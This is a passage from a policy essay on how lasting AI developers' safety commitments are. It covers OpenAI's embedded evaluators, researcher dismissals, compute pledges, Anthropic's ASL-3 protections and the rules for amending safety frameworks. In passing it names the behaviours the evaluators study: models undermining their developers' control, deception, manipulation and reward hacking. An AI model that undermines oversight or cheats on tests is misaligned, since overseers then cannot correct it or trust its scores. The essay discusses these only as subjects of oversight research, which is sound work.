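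Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" as well. On 16 November it announced something narrower in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
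- Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems during training.

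The terms for Apollo are the clearest. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its report. It can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may also ask the assessors to delay publication.

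OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo may talk to freely. Anyone else who approaches Apollo's staff can have a substantive conversation with them only after OpenAI is involved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

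Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite credible groups but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the promise of employee-like access shrank in about nine weeks, before any evaluator had used it. The short terms are also a weakness, because an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle in the first report.

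### Staff can object without losing their jobs

Evaluators often need employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and cited an investigation that found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

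The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and he answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that what OpenAI said about the dismissals might have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. Without knowing what the three shared, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished dissent or enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule. Either way, the case exposed a gap in staff protection. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator, and OpenAI decided whether the researchers had broken its own rules. Before approaching Apollo, an employee who isn't on its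 approved list now has to consider the dismissals and the fact that OpenAI will find out.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic expanded the ways staff can report breaches of the RSP and added an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation, according to its log. The informal option is valuable because people who notice a problem are often unsure whether it breaks a rule. But a channel for reporting violations can't do much about an amendment, because once the board has rewritten the rule, there is no violation to report.

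A company could close part of the gap by naming the evaluators its staff may speak to and listing what staff may show them. Someone outside management would then decide any dispute over confidentiality before the company could dismiss anyone.

### The company promises a definite share of resources

When a commitment sets a clear minimum for resources, a safety team doesn't have to defend its budget every quarter. Williams and Freund proposed a minimum budget or staffing level for Anthropic's safety goals, which they thought would be relatively cheap. Outsiders could then check whether the company was supplying the resources, even if they couldn't yet judge the quality of the research.

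Giving resources away is a stronger commitment than promising a budget. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's list of commercially costly steps in October included a contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. A company can refuse a team's request for next quarter's chips, as OpenAI's leaders did, but it can't easily take back shares it has handed over.

A company can spend the amount it promised and still learn nothing, which would be means–ends decoupling. It can also relabel work it would have paid for anyway. A pledge to spend money on "safety" makes this easier than a pledge to study a named problem.

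### The safeguards already exist

A safeguard usually costs more to build than to keep. In the earlier worked example, $180.5 million of outside pressure wasn't enough to make a company accept a delay costing $600 million. Suppose the company has finished the safeguards, and running them costs $50 million a year. The same pressure is more than enough to make it keep them, even if it places no value on restraint.

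Anthropic's ASL-3 protections fit this pattern. They had been running for nine months when the company dropped its commitment to pause, and Williams and Freund observed that version 3.0 lowered none of the existing protections. By then Anthropic also had staff running the safeguards. Tilcsik found at the government agency he studied that people hired to operate a rule can come to defend it.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic kept the protections because it thought they worked. Amodei wrote that the company had seen worrying results in trials of whether its models helped people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use the models for biological weapons. Even so, Anthropic could easily have given up the protections if they had cost more.

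Existing safeguards also become less effective over time. A classifier that stops today's attackers may fail against next year's, so a company that only keeps what it has built will become less safe as its models improve. Some of what a company builds is also easy to dismantle, as when OpenAI closed the Superalignment team by reassigning its members.

### Which commitments survived?

The main cases in the table differ in who could change the commitment as well as in what happened to it.

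| Commitment | Who could change it | Other features that might help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge | Google | None | Deleted |
| OpenAI's compute pledge | OpenAI | A share and a period, both ambiguous | Reinterpreted |
| Anthropic's pause | The board, after consulting the LTBT | Internal reporting channel | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | The board, after consulting the LTBT | Internal reporting channel; safeguards already running | Kept |
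| Anthropic's two military limits | Anthropic and the customer together | Written into contracts | Kept, with the loss of Pentagon business |
| OpenAI's rule to halt at Critical | OpenAI's leaders, whom the board may overrule | None strong enough to force compliance | Wording kept, applied leniently |
| Attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI | OpenAI can't change them alone | Advance notice of governance changes | In force, with no public test of the power to halt |

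The most useful comparison is between Anthropic's commitment to pause and its ASL-3 protections. Both belonged to the same policy, under the same board and trust, so the trust can't explain why the protections survived and the commitment to pause didn't. The protections were already running, while a pause would have required a large future sacrifice. But that wasn't the only difference, because a pause might also have let rivals overtake Anthropic, and the commitment depended on security standards that the company doubted it could meet alone.

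This evidence is very thin because it covers only seven commitments from three companies, and every outcome has several possible causes. Anthropic's military limits survived partly because the chief executive defended them and most customers didn't need the forbidden uses. People also notice broken promises more than kept ones, so the table probably leaves out some commitments that lasted.

With those reservations, the record best supports safeguards that already exist. The case for outside control over amendments is mostly theoretical, because no developer has let an outsider veto changes to its safety framework and then come under pressure to weaken it. Embedded evaluators are too new to judge, and most of their terms have not ended.

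### A compute pledge that would be harder to escape

OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge lacked most of these features. Here is an invented version that uses the same hypothetical 100 units of computing power as before:

> By 5 July 2027, we will give 20 units of computing power to research on how people can control AI systems smarter than themselves. This is one-fifth of the 100 units that we owned or had on order on 5 July 2023. Routine tests of our products do not count. The research will receive at least 5 units a year, including at least 1 unit each quarter. An outside auditor will publish the total within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If we fall short, we will start no new training run larger than 10 units until we have made up the difference. We may weaken this pledge only if our nonprofit's independent directors agree, and only 60 days after publishing the change and our reasons.

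The total used to calculate the promised share is now a published number, and the phrase "on order" makes clear whether undelivered chips count. The promise is tied to a research problem rather than a team, so dissolving the team wouldn't end it.

If the researchers had received only 0.4 units in the first quarter, the auditor would have published the shortfall by early November 2023, about two weeks before the board fired Altman. OpenAI would have owed 0.6 units and could not have started a run larger than 10 units until it supplied them. Breaking the promise would have saved much less computing power than it delayed, and the team would not have needed Sutskever to plead on its behalf.

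The rewritten pledge would give the research no more compute than the narrow reading of the original, so the research's share would still shrink as the company grew. A company could instead promise a fifth of each year's compute, but if it thinks it would never give that much, it should promise the smaller amount.

The pledge's amendment rule might have failed in practice. Most of the directors who voted to fire Altman left the board when he returned, and their successors could have approved a weaker pledge. The auditor would also have to decide which experiments counted as research on controlling smarter systems, and OpenAI would have reason to argue for a broad definition. Publishing short descriptions of the largest projects would let other researchers challenge the accounts.

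### Rules that can change

Companies can reasonably object that they write rules before they understand the technology. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area hadn't been explicitly designed to provide the sixfold buffer that its first Responsible Scaling Policy called for, and that its techniques couldn't predict with confidence how close a model was to being dangerous. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking whether it followed them. Keeping the buffer unchanged would have required staff to claim a precision they didn't have. Williams and Freund also expect today's frameworks to become unsuitable and want companies to keep revising them.

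A company can replace a bad measurement without giving up the protection. If nobody can estimate a sixfold buffer, the company could test more often. If a model passed at 90 units of effective compute, testing after every doubling would bring its next test forward from 360 units to 180. This would take more staff time, but it would still serve the purpose of the failed rule.

An amendment rule can also treat tightening and loosening differently. A company could tighten its framework at once, but before loosening it, the company would have to give notice and convince an outside evaluator that the new version still covered the models the old one was meant to cover. In the invented chemical-weapons clause from earlier, the company wanted to raise the threshold from one half to nine-tenths. The evaluator could have a control group attempt the same exercise with an ordinary search engine. If the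 group also completed more than half of it, the evaluator would approve the change. If the group completed hardly any of it, the model that scored 0.6 would have to wait for its safeguards.

Some changes can't wait for an experiment. For instance, a company might discover that a required monitoring tool leaks private data. The framework could allow the company to waive the rule for 30 days if it published its reasons. Only someone outside the company could renew the waiver, and without renewal the old rule would return. A competitor clause could work the same way. A company facing a reckless rival would have to show the evidence and ask again each month, rather than withdraw the rule for good.

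Outside reviewers will sometimes be slow or wrong, and they will usually know less than the company's engineers. If they refuse a good change, they might hold back a harmless model or keep a useful tool from defenders, but the company could return with better evidence. If managers approve a bad change and the company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
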